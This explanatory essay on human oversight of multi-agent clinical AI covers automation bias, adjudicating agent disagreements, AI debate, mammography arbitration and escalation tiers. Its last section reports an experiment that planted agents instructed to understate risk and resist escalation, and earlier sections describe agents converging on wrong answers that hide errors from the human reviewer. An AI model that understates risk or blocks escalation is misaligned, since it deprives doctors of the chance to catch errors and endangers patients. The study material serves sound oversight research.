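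g-AMIE's reviewers edited freely, and often not for the better. The more familiar worry about sign-off is that people will approve too much. Automation bias was first described in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, and researchers later documented it among clinicians using decision-support software. Parasuraman and Manzey, whose 2010 analysis *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, explained it by how people divide their attention. Reviewers skip independent checks more often when they have a lot else to think about.

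*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that the bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them to. If the clinic's summary called the patient "stable on 5 mg daily", a doctor who approved the order with the patient's message open would make an error of commission. A doctor who ordered no blood test because the summary did not mention one would make an error of omission.

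A wrong AI suggestion can make a human reviewer much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced readers' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and the task was a single rating, so these figures don't apply directly to a physician who reads a whole note.

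In a newer randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

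The group with the flawed advice scored 14.0 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. If the three cases with correct advice were unaffected, the loss on the other three would be about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

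Putting deliberate errors in half the cases is a severe test. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the errors were the model's own and much rarer. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. In 12 readings, pathologists adopted a wrong answer in a way that met the study's strict definition of harm. That is 0.2% of all readings, but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong.

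The 0.2% measures how often patients would be affected when the AI is this accurate. The 10% is closer to what a clinic needs to know about its reviewers, because it would still apply if an unfamiliar kind of case caused the AI to make more mistakes. The 10% is much lower than the rate in the mammography experiment, so susceptibility evidently varies a great deal with the task and how the advice is presented.

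None of these experiments used a multi-agent system, but their results probably apply to sign-off because the reviewer still receives one finished recommendation, however many agents produced it. If the system also reports that several agents agreed, the reviewer may be more inclined to approve it, as Xie and colleagues warned.

### Remedies for superficial review

**Judging before seeing the AI's answer.** A reviewer who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of when to show the AI's opinion, with 70 US clinicians. One group saw it from the start. The other answered alone first, then saw the AI's opinion and a list of where it agreed and disagreed with their own, and could revise their answers.

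The group that saw the AI's answer first scored 85% and the group that answered first scored 82%, against 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant. The group that saw the AI's answer first did better by 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that lead to action. But the trial included no deliberately wrong advice, and the AI alone scored 87% (the abstract gives 90%), so clinicians could score well by following it closely. The trial therefore cannot show whether answering first protects a reviewer when the AI is wrong.

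Its transcripts also suggested that the AI did not always analyse cases independently. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI had instructions to analyse the case itself before considering them. A clinic that wants two independent opinions should withhold the doctor's answer until the AI has given its own.

**Showing the evidence.** *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an AI assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them. 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their initial wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

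How they used the advice depended heavily on whether the citations looked supportive:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

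When citations seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, physicians who had the right answer gave it up about two times in three. The numbers in the second row are small, and this was not a randomised comparison. Physicians who were already wavering may have been more likely to see support in a source. Every physician saw citations, so the study does not show how physicians would have done without them. All the physicians recorded their own answer before seeing CORA's, so answering first did not always prevent them from giving up a right answer.

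Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. A system usually chooses a citation or explanation to support its answer, but the original record can contain evidence against that answer, as the woman's message about her tablets does. I would therefore put the patient's own words on the clinic doctor's screen before adding any citations.

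**Flagging doubtful answers.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which averaged scores from three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

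This is the most direct evidence here that changing the reviewer's screen can reduce the damage from wrong advice. The trial tested the two cues together, so it does not show which one helped. The traffic light may also work less well outside the trial. Another model is likely to detect an error that a researcher inserted, but models often share the errors they make naturally, so the light could be green even when the advice is wrong.

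**Seeding known errors.** The trials above planted mistakes to test physicians. A clinic could do this routinely by slipping a few faulty drafts into the doctor's queue and having the software block them from reaching a pharmacy. Because the clinic would know which drafts were faulty, it could calculate a catch rate without having pharmacists reread old cases. If the doctor corrected 14 of 20 seeded drafts, the estimate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%. The seeded errors would need to resemble real ones, including omissions, or the estimate would be too high.

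It is less certain whether seeding also keeps reviewers alert, because the trials did not test it as a routine measure. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals who use generative AI for documentation, hints that it might. Respondents reported checking about 70% of AI-drafted content on average, and those who had seen the tools make errors reported checking more thoroughly. But these are self-reports, and careful checkers may simply find more errors.

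A clinic has to decide what counts as an error before it can tell whether reviewers are catching more of them. *One note in three* (2026) audited notes from three AI scribes, which draft consultation records for clinicians to sign. It found a verified failure in between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes, depending on the standard applied. A doctor could therefore have a high catch rate by one standard and a low one by another for the same decisions.

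### Why keep a person at the end

The strongest reason for final sign-off is that it puts every case in front of a person, including those in which all the agents agreed and no rule flagged a risk. Even if the hospital's letter about spironolactone had never reached the clinic, a doctor who remembered the patient's heart trouble, or who read that she felt washed out, could still ask what else she was taking, though they might not think to. The g-AMIE reviewers' success in correcting invented details shows that people can fix errors in a finished document when the source is beside it.

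Sign-off also gives each decision a named, responsible person. In Google's design, the physician who authorises the message remains accountable for the diagnosis and plan, just as a senior doctor does when supervising a nurse practitioner. The patient knows whom to ask, and someone has the authority to refuse. That matters wherever a decision can harm a person who cannot easily contest it, as with insurance denials. But naming someone does not ensure a good review. Wu and colleagues observe that developers expect physicians to take responsibility for every output, while the models cannot reliably indicate when an output is uncertain. A doctor accountable for 220 renewals a day needs enough time to read them and must be free to reject them.

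On this evidence, final sign-off makes most sense when the reviewer knows things the agents do not, can see the original record, and is at least as good as the agents at the decision. It makes less sense for a generalist to rewrite a diagnosis that the system handles better. The doctor might do more good by checking the facts behind the diagnosis and the safety of the next steps. Sign-off is also a poor way to find the few doubtful cases in a long queue, because a merged summary makes a renewal the agents disagreed on look much like a routine one. The agents' separate answers, before the orchestrator merges them, contain some of the information the doctor would need to tell the two kinds of renewal apart.

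## A person deciding between agents that disagree

Under adjudication, a person reads only the cases on which the agents disagree. The clinic's doctor would read about 15 renewals a day instead of 220, each with an objection attached. Reading fewer renewals is worthwhile only if the agents tend to disagree on the cases they get wrong, and if the doctor settles their disagreements better than a vote would.

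### From separate answers to a split

The designer gives two or more agents the same question and stops them from reading one another's answers. The software stores each answer with its reasons and sources, then compares the answers. This is easy when the answers are single words like "renew" and "hold", but harder with free text, because "hold until she has a potassium test" and "renew once the blood results are back" describe the same decision. Designers commonly have the software group answers that imply each other and count the groups. If there is more than one group, or if the answers are spread across the groups more evenly than a set limit allows, the software stops the case and puts it in the doctor's queue.

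The doctor then sees the rival answers side by side, with the evidence for each. In the ramipril case, one agent recommends renewing the prescription because the dose has not changed, and the other recommends holding it because the patient has a new drug and the last blood test is old. Both agents have their facts right, so the doctor has to judge whether the same dose is still safe with the new drug, which cannot be settled by counting votes. Both answers could also be wrong, so the doctor needs a way to reject both, perhaps by supplying two weeks of tablets and booking a blood test.

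### Measuring how divided the agents are

The simplest measure of agreement is the vote share, the fraction of agents that chose the leading answer. Entropy measures how widely the votes are spread. If pᵢ is the share of votes for answer i, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Entropy is zero when every agent agrees.

Suppose three of five agents return "renew" and two return "hold". The vote share for "renew" is 60%. The entropy is −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits. The maximum for two answers is 1 bit, so this panel is close to evenly divided.

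| Votes among five agents | Vote share | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 0 |
| 4–1 | 80% | 0.722 |
| 3–2 | 60% | 0.971 |
| 3–1–1 | 60% | 1.371 |

With two possible answers and a fixed number of agents, both measures rank cases in the same order, so the clinic may as well use the vote share. Entropy helps when there are more answers, as in the last row, where the dissenting agents also disagree with each other. Neither measure reflects the evidence behind the answers, so if only two of the five agents had received the hospital's letter about spironolactone, they would still lose the vote.

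### How well disagreement predicts error

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tests these measures on a medical question-answering system. The system takes eight answers from one small language model, Qwen3-8B. If they differ, it retrieves medical documents, shows the model the documents and the previous answers, and asks again. It stops when all eight agree or after eight rounds.

The researchers scored each measure by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A useless measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, first-round agreement scored 0.677 and first-round entropy 0.681. On two other medical question sets, both measures scored between 0.64 and 0.70. Disagreement therefore predicts errors, but only weakly. A score built from 34 features of the discussion reached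 only 0.696 on MedQA.

Agreement at the end of the discussion scored 0.512, which is no better than chance. The system keeps going until everyone agrees, so almost every question ends with a 100% vote share. It also instructs the model to answer "towards lower entropy", which in effect means to converge. The first-round votes were informative because nothing had yet pushed them towards agreement. When all eight votes agreed in the first round, 13.4% of the answers were wrong, compared with 58.2% when agreement took until the fourth round. A system that stores only the final vote loses this difference, so the software has to save each answer before discussion begins.

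Agents can all agree in the first round and still be wrong. On MedQA, all eight answers matched in the first round on 746 questions (about 59%), and 100 of those answers were wrong. A person who adjudicated every first-round split would have read about 41% of the questions and seen none of those 100 errors. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. This is a severe test because eight samples from one small model are more likely to share errors than answers from eight different models. But the contrast between the two sets shows that unanimity is weaker evidence of correctness when the agents are less competent at the kind of question they face.

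Wang and colleagues then tried to break false agreement. For each unanimous answer, the system searched for documents that supported a different one and asked the model again. The majority abandoned a wrong answer in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases, depending on the question set, and a right answer in 3.3% to 5.5%. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without documents overturned none of the 746 answers. A designer who wants real objections therefore has to supply new evidence, because an instruction to disagree may not produce any.

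Most wrong agreements survived this challenge too. Wang and colleagues combined it with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another. With both checks, they could release 55% of the unanimous MedQA answers with an error rate of 9.0%, down from 13.4%. The other 45% would go to a clinician. That is a lot for clinicians to review for a modest improvement, though a clinic could loosen or tighten the threshold with more data from its own cases.

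Voting does not remove the need for a person either. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compares three-model ensembles with their best single member. Across 12 of its comparisons, the ensemble was more accurate in three and less accurate in nine. A hospital may not know in advance which model will be best, so an ensemble can still be a sensible choice. The paper also reports how often all three models chose the same wrong option, which it calls synchronized failure. Any clinic that relies on adjudication needs this figure for its own agents, because these errors never reach the adjudicator.

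### People judging between debating models

When a disagreement between agents reaches the doctor, the doctor has to choose between two opposing arguments. Researchers have used AI debate to study whether reading such arguments leads to better decisions. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors.

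Khan and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known early support for debate. In their experiments, where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgements. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also describes less encouraging results. Short debates without full access to the text had failed to help judges in 2022, and when the debaters had no private information, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. A clinic resembles Khan's set-up if the agents have read the whole record and the doctor has not, but if the doctor already knows everything the agents do, it resembles the less favourable set-up in which debaters have no private information.

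Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments with 507 people recruited online. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical subject, such as supersonic air travel. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words per side, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Another group questioned a single AI advocate, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

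These results are weaker than the headline suggests. More than two in five judges still chose the false statement after reading the debate, compared with the one in two expected from guessing. The two groups also started ten points apart. Their final scores differ by nine points, but the percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the cause of that difference.

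*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment, supports the same conclusion with a clearer comparison. People judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing one advocate. Among people who began with mainstream scientific views, the single advocate lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

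Final sign-off partly resembles the single-advocate condition, since the doctor reads one finished recommendation and the case for it. But the comparison overstates the advantage of adjudication. The researchers assigned some advocates to the wrong answer, whereas a competent system recommends the right one most of the time. The judges were also lay people reading short arguments, while a doctor can check the patient's record. Reading two opposing arguments probably helps the doctor most when the system's usual answer is wrong, but it takes extra time in every other case.

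How a clinic collects judgements also matters. When Carro and colleagues combined their participants' separate judgements into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the case afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. If two doctors share a difficult case, they should each write down a decision before they talk. Across the debate and discussion groups, 74.0% of judgements made with a reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right, compared with 61.3% of all judgements. An adjudicator who is unsure could reasonably pass the case to a colleague.

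Replacing the human judge with another agent has produced inconsistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 acting as judges discussed a debate and had to reach consensus, those in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. Panels that started with a correct majority became less accurate. An agent that resolves disagreements before a person sees them can therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one and leave the person no disagreement to judge.

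### When a radiologist and an AI system disagree

Breast screening provides far more evidence, from real cancers and experienced adjudicators. In many programmes, two radiologists read each woman's X-ray images separately. If they disagree, a further reader or a panel decides whether to recall her for more tests. Some centres send every case with a suspicious reading to this stage, which British services call arbitration. When a programme adds an AI reader, this existing stage can also handle disagreements between the AI and a radiologist.

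*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the ScreenTrustCAD trial at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system read each case without seeing one another's opinions. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed the images while viewing the AI's score and markings. Because all three read every case, the researchers could work out what each pair would have found.

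In Germany's PRAIM study, the disagreement comes earlier. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a "safety net" that gives no alert while the radiologist reads. If the radiologist judges the images normal but the AI rates them highly suspicious, an alert marks the area of concern, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. Accepting it can send the case on to a consensus conference. The radiologist therefore resolves the first disagreement while being a party to it. PRAIM was not a randomised trial, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, but the researchers adjusted for differences between readers and cases.

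Two recent British studies test AI as a second or additional reader. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past images from two London centres and replaced the second reader's opinion with that of Google's AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases afresh. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, which kept the usual two human readers. The AI's opinion appeared only if it flagged a woman whom they had decided not to recall, and human arbitrators then reviewed the case.

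| Study and women included | Cancers found | Recalls | Cases for a panel or arbitrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues, 55,581 | 261 with one radiologist and AI, 250 with two radiologists | 4% lower with one radiologist and AI | 6,002 flagged by at least one of the three readers |
| Eisemann and colleagues, 461,818 | 6.7 per 1,000 with AI, 5.7 without | 37.4 per 1,000 with AI, 38.3 without | 112.7 per 1,000 with AI, 111.1 without |
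| Warren and colleagues, 45,602 | 7.8 per 1,000 with AI, 7.6 without | 3.9% with AI, 4.2% without | 5,283 with AI, 3,449 without |
| de Vries and colleagues, 10,889 | 117 with the extra review, 106 without | 11.3% higher with the extra review | 1,345 extra reviews |

Averaging these rows would be a mistake. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, calculated a pooled result for ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish MASAI trial (in which an AI score determined how many radiologists read each case) and a Korean study, but advised readers not to use it because the three studies addressed different questions. Adding AI did not reduce cancer detection in any of the rows, and clearly increased it in some.

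The effect on arbitration depended on local rules. In London, one centre arbitrated only disagreements, and its caseload rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. The other already arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall, so its caseload rose by only 22%. Across both centres, human screening reads halved. Warren and colleagues estimated a 40% saving in reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read. Under the same assumption, the published counts give a saving of about 34%. The AI could not read a further 8.7% of women's images, so two people would still have to read those.

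Adding an AI reader without removing a human one increases the review workload. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 10 of 115 cancers were flagged only by the AI, while the number of cases for consensus discussion rose from 1,403 to 2,264, or about 86 extra discussions for each of those 10 cancers. In GEMINI, there were about 122 extra reviews per extra cancer, but 63% of them took no more than 30 seconds.

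### Cancers that the arbitrators dismissed

A human adjudicator can lose the benefit of a correct AI by overruling it. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found that the trial's panel acted on flags from the AI much less often than on flags from a radiologist. The panel recalled 86 of the 1,886 women flagged only by the AI (4.6%), compared with 263 of the 1,858 flagged only by one radiologist (14.2%). Yet cancer was more common among the recalled women whom the AI had flagged, with 19 cases among the 86 (22%), compared with 9 among the 263 flagged by a radiologist (3.4%).

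This pattern suggests that the panel held the AI's flags to a stricter standard. It does not show how many cancers the panel dismissed, because the other 1,800 women had no further tests. The panel may have been good at picking out the few AI flags that pointed to cancer. PRAIM has the same gap. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Those counts do not show how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected alerts.

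Warren and colleagues had 39 months of follow-up, so they could look for the missed cancers. In 93 cases, the AI had flagged a woman who had cancer or later developed it, and the arbitrators overruled the flag. Routine screening had found 13 of these cancers at the time. Symptoms revealed another 28 before the next screening, which found the remaining 52. Another reader may also have flagged some of the 93 cases, since the second centre arbitrated even when both readers wanted to recall the woman.

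These decisions removed most of the AI's advantage in early detection. Before arbitration, the first radiologist or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that would later cause symptoms between screenings. After arbitration, the share still marked for recall was 8.8%. With two human readers, the figures were 15.4% and 5.9%. Arbitration therefore reduced the advantage of using the AI from 17 percentage points to about 3.

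The arbitrators often had good reasons. The researchers could compare the AI's markings with the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only the wrong place. Recalling those women might have led to a search in the wrong part of the breast. The AI also made more false markings than usual in the overruled cases, and it did not examine earlier images, which the arbitrators could use to see whether an area had changed. In Aberdeen, the most common reason for dismissing a flag was a lack of change since the previous screening, which accounted for 53.6% of the 1,290 dismissals. The women in that study do not yet have three years of follow-up, so nobody knows how many dismissals were mistaken.

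Always deferring to the AI would be worse. The London arbitrators correctly overruled its flags on 2,307 women without cancer. Accepting every flag they overruled would have meant recalling about 25 healthy women for each additional cancer, compared with about four under the actual AI-assisted process. The arbitrators needed better information to tell the 93 women with cancer from the 2,307 without it. Warren and colleagues suggest showing the AI's confidence in each marking, having the AI use earlier images, and telling readers which of its flags proved correct.

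When agents disagree, it also matters which one raised the concern. In PRAIM's AI group, 8,032 examinations went to a consensus conference although the AI had tagged them as normal, and 20 of those women had cancer. The 1,077 accepted safety-net alerts led to ten times as many diagnoses. The two sets are not directly comparable, because the safety net is triggered only when the AI rates an examination as highly suspicious, and a radiologist then had to accept the alert. But the gap is wide enough that an adjudicator should know which reader raised the concern and how often that reader's concerns have been right. A clinic could keep the same record for its agents, listing cases where the interaction agent returned "hold" and another agent returned "renew" separately from cases where the reverse happened.

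### When both readers are AI agents

In all four screening studies in the table, at least one person looked at every woman's images. If two AI agents handle the clinic's renewals and only their disagreements reach the doctor, nobody reads the cases where the agents agree. The screening results therefore cannot justify releasing those cases without review. ScreenTrustCAD also examined the AI reading alone, and the AI found 246 cancers compared with 250 for two radiologists, but the radiologists still decided whom to recall.

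A radiologist and an image-reading system are also quite different kinds of reader. Two language models are more likely to make the same mistakes, so if a second agent replaced the radiologist, more mistakes would probably go unnoticed because both agents agreed.

The adjudicator's bias may change too. Screening panels seemed to favour a colleague's judgement over the machine's, but a doctor choosing between two agents has no colleague to favour and might instead lean towards the more fluent argument or the one that comes last. Carro and colleagues had their debaters argue simultaneously because earlier work found that judges could favour the second speaker. The clinic's software could vary the order of the two answers and remove labels such as "senior pharmacist agent", which contain no information about the evidence.

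Language agents can quote the letter or test result behind an answer so that the doctor can check it, whereas the London system drew boxes on an image without giving a reason. But the agents' mistakes may be harder to count, because a clinic may never learn that a renewal was wrong, while screening programmes eventually learn which women developed cancer. Any independent rereading of a sample would therefore have to include cases where the agents agreed as well as those where they disagreed.

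### Disagreements about priorities

Some disagreements have no correct answer for the adjudicator to find. Suppose two agents calculate correctly but propose different clinic timetables. The first has an average wait of 20 minutes and 60 minutes of staff overtime a day, and the second has an average wait of 35 minutes and 10 minutes of overtime. The first timetable cuts the average wait by 15 minutes but adds 50 minutes of overtime, so it is better only if a minute off the average wait is worth more than 3.3 minutes of overtime. Somebody has to choose how much overtime a minute off the wait is worth, because no patient record contains that number.

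In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents could supply such weights. Agents acting as intake worker, care provider and scheduler rated the importance of patients' waiting time, staff idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. They then revised their ratings over three rounds, exchanging only scores in some runs and both scores and arguments in others. Discussion sometimes erased the differences between roles and sometimes reversed them. Averaging the original scores kept those differences in the ratings being averaged.

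In a second test, agents playing a patient, a physician and an operations manager chose between pairs of emergency department arrangements. Their choices depended largely on which option came first. Knowing the waiting times and opening hours improved predictions of their choices for only two of the six combinations of model and role. A role-playing agent's preference may therefore only reflect how the software presents the question. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether the ratings matched what real patients or staff want.

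Averaging the agents' weights is itself a way of choosing between the timetables. Suppose the intake agent puts 80% of the weight on waiting time and the provider agent puts 50% on it. The first timetable wins only if waiting time gets more than 77%, so the average of 65% selects the second, even though nobody at the clinic has decided that patients should wait longer. When Boresta and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the weights, the best schedule changed in 10 of 16 outpatient comparisons, so small differences in stated priorities can change the outcome.

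For a disagreement of this kind, the software should show the person the drawbacks of each option and which group would bear them, and let the person decide how much weight to give each drawback. That person should be someone who can answer for the choice to the people affected, such as a practice manager who has consulted staff and patients. Overruling the agents in this case is not an error, so it should not count towards a catch rate or a wrong-override rate.

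Many disputes contain both kinds of disagreement. Whether the woman on ramipril has had a recent potassium test is a question of fact, and someone should check her records before anyone argues about what to do. The choice between a few days without her tablets and a small risk of high potassium depends partly on medical judgement and partly on her circumstances. If she lives an hour from the nearest clinic, she may want a say in how soon she comes in for the test.

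## Escalation of risky or uncertain steps to a person

Escalation can alert the doctor to a renewal that every agent approves, which a check for disagreement between agents cannot do, because a single warning sign is enough to stop a case. In the ramipril example, a rule about old potassium tests would send the order to the doctor even if both agents had returned "renew". The doctor has more cases to review when the clinic acts on more warning signs, but a dangerous case that shows none of those signs can still go through without review.

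### What sends a case to a person

A fixed rule escalates a step based on the action itself. A clinic might stop any order above a maximum daily dose, a bank might stop any payment above £10,000, and either might stop any step that nobody can undo. Ordinary software can enforce such a rule outside the agents, so it works even when every agent is confident and wrong, and an inspector can read it and predict what it will do. But a rule can fail when its data is wrong. A dose check would not catch the error in the record of the woman who takes her tablets every other day, because the intake agent entered the usual 5 mg daily. Rules about single actions also miss totals. An agent that pays an £18,000 invoice in two equal payments stays under the bank's limit unless the software adds them together.

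An uncertainty score estimates how likely the system is to be wrong. The software can ask a model to state its confidence, use the probabilities the model assigned to the words it chose, or repeat the question and measure how much the answers vary. A score can flag an unusual case that no rule covers. It fails when the system is consistently wrong, as with the unanimous wrong answers in Wang and colleagues' exam-question test.

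An agent can also ask for help. A records agent might report that a hospital letter mentions a drug missing from the patient's list, which tells the doctor where to look. Similarly, a driverless car might call a remote worker when it cannot interpret a junction. *AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) proposes a clinical AI that checks its own uncertainty, context and ethical alignment and hands doubtful decisions to a person, but the proposal has had no clinical test. An agent can only report problems it notices, so requests for help are a useful addition to a fixed rule but a poor substitute for one when the action is irreversible.

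### Missed and unnecessary escalations

A score needs a threshold, the value above which a case goes to a person. Suppose the clinic's software estimates the chance of error for each of the day's 220 renewals, and 20 of the drafts are wrong. The table compares two thresholds, using invented counts.

| Escalate if the estimated chance of error is above | Cases escalated | Wrong drafts among them | Unnecessary escalations | Missed escalations |
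|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 5% | 75 | 16 | 59 | 4 |

The lower threshold sends the doctor six more wrong drafts and 39 more correct ones. If the doctor has five hours, the time for each case falls from ten minutes to four, and the catch rate may fall too. The higher threshold sends the same 30 cases as the earlier escalation example, in which eleven wrong prescriptions still went out. At the lower threshold, fewer than eleven go out as long as the doctor corrects at least 10 of the 16 wrong drafts and introduces no errors into the correct ones. The lower threshold can therefore still reduce errors if the doctor is somewhat less attentive, but the best threshold also depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with the time lost reviewing correct drafts.

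The threshold can vary by drug. An error with a blood thinner can kill, so the clinic might escalate those renewals at a 2% chance of error and renewals of a skin cream at 20%. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about one in fifty of the cases scored at 2% is wrong. If a model reports 95% confidence on almost everything, a threshold does little to separate risky renewals from safe ones.

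An uncertainty threshold also doesn't account for how likely the person is to be wrong. Suppose the agents have a 30% chance of being wrong about a rare drug interaction, and the clinic's doctor has a 40% chance. Handing the case over would make an error more likely. Learned deferral trains a system to hand over a case only when the person's estimated error rate is lower than the system's by enough to justify the time. The system learns which features of a case predict an error by each of them from past cases that include its own answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. The rare interaction would stay with the agents, or go to a specialist pharmacist if the system had also learned from pharmacists' answers.

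Such training data are hard to obtain. The clinic needs its doctors' answers on ordinary cases as well as difficult ones, but once the system is running, it records their answers only on the cases it hands over. It therefore cannot detect when a doctor gets better at the other cases. A doctor who is accurate with 30 cases a day may be less accurate with 75, so deferring more cases can make the system's estimate of the doctor's accuracy wrong. The systems described below all use simpler triggers.

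### Escalation through tiers of AI agents

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-agent system built around escalation, with up to three tiers modelled on the way a nurse refers a case to a physician and a physician to a specialist. Every tier consists of AI agents, and a person becomes involved only if the system escalates the case to one.

A recruiting agent reads the case and lists the expertise the case needs, such as pharmacy or cardiology. A routing agent then assigns each expert to a tier, with at most three agents in the first, two in the second and one in the third. The experts are general-purpose language models instructed to play a role.

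Each expert returns a risk rating from low to critical, a confidence score from 0 to 1, its reasons, and a flag for whether to escalate. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case for up to three turns and reach a joint view. The case goes to the next tier if any one of them flags it for escalation or they jointly decide to escalate it. That tier can accept the case or return it with feedback. In the experiments, the second tier accepted 85.0% of the escalations it received and the third tier accepted 70.1%. A final agent reads all the opinions and discussions, then issues a risk level and a recommendation.

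In one example, a doctor had prescribed the wrong medicines to a 21-year-old on home dialysis and asked for help writing a text message to apologize. The pharmacist agent in the first tier rated the case high-risk and escalated it, and the second tier agreed. The final agent raised the rating to critical and recommended investigating the error immediately. A system that checked only the message's wording could have missed the danger to the patient.

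A flagged case may still not reach a higher tier. The next tier can refuse it, and the acceptance rates do not show how many refusals were correct. The system also recruits all its agents at the start, so if the routing agent assigns none to the second tier, a case flagged by the first tier goes straight to the final decision. An early judgement that a request is routine can therefore prevent later escalation, which is a risk for a clinic where most requests are routine.

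### Why the first tier matters most

The researchers removed agents from one tier at a time and ran the system on a set of unethical medical requests. Safety fell most when they removed the three first-tier agents, less when they removed the second tier, and least when they removed the single third-tier agent. This is expected because the first tier reads every case and influences which ones go further. But the comparison also reflects how many agents they removed from each tier.

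Two other experiments support this conclusion. Putting the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above them was almost as safe as using the strongest models throughout, while the reverse order was less safe. Giving every agent a third-tier role was worse than giving every agent a first-tier role, and the full tiered system did better than either. For the clinic, this suggests spending money on a good intake agent before buying an expensive model for hard cases, because a hard case that the intake agent misreads may never reach that model.

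The researchers also planted agents told to understate risk and resist escalation. Safety fell as the share of these agents rose, though less than in two other multi-agent designs. Tiers therefore offer some protection against one agent's bad judgement, but much less when several agents make the same mistake.

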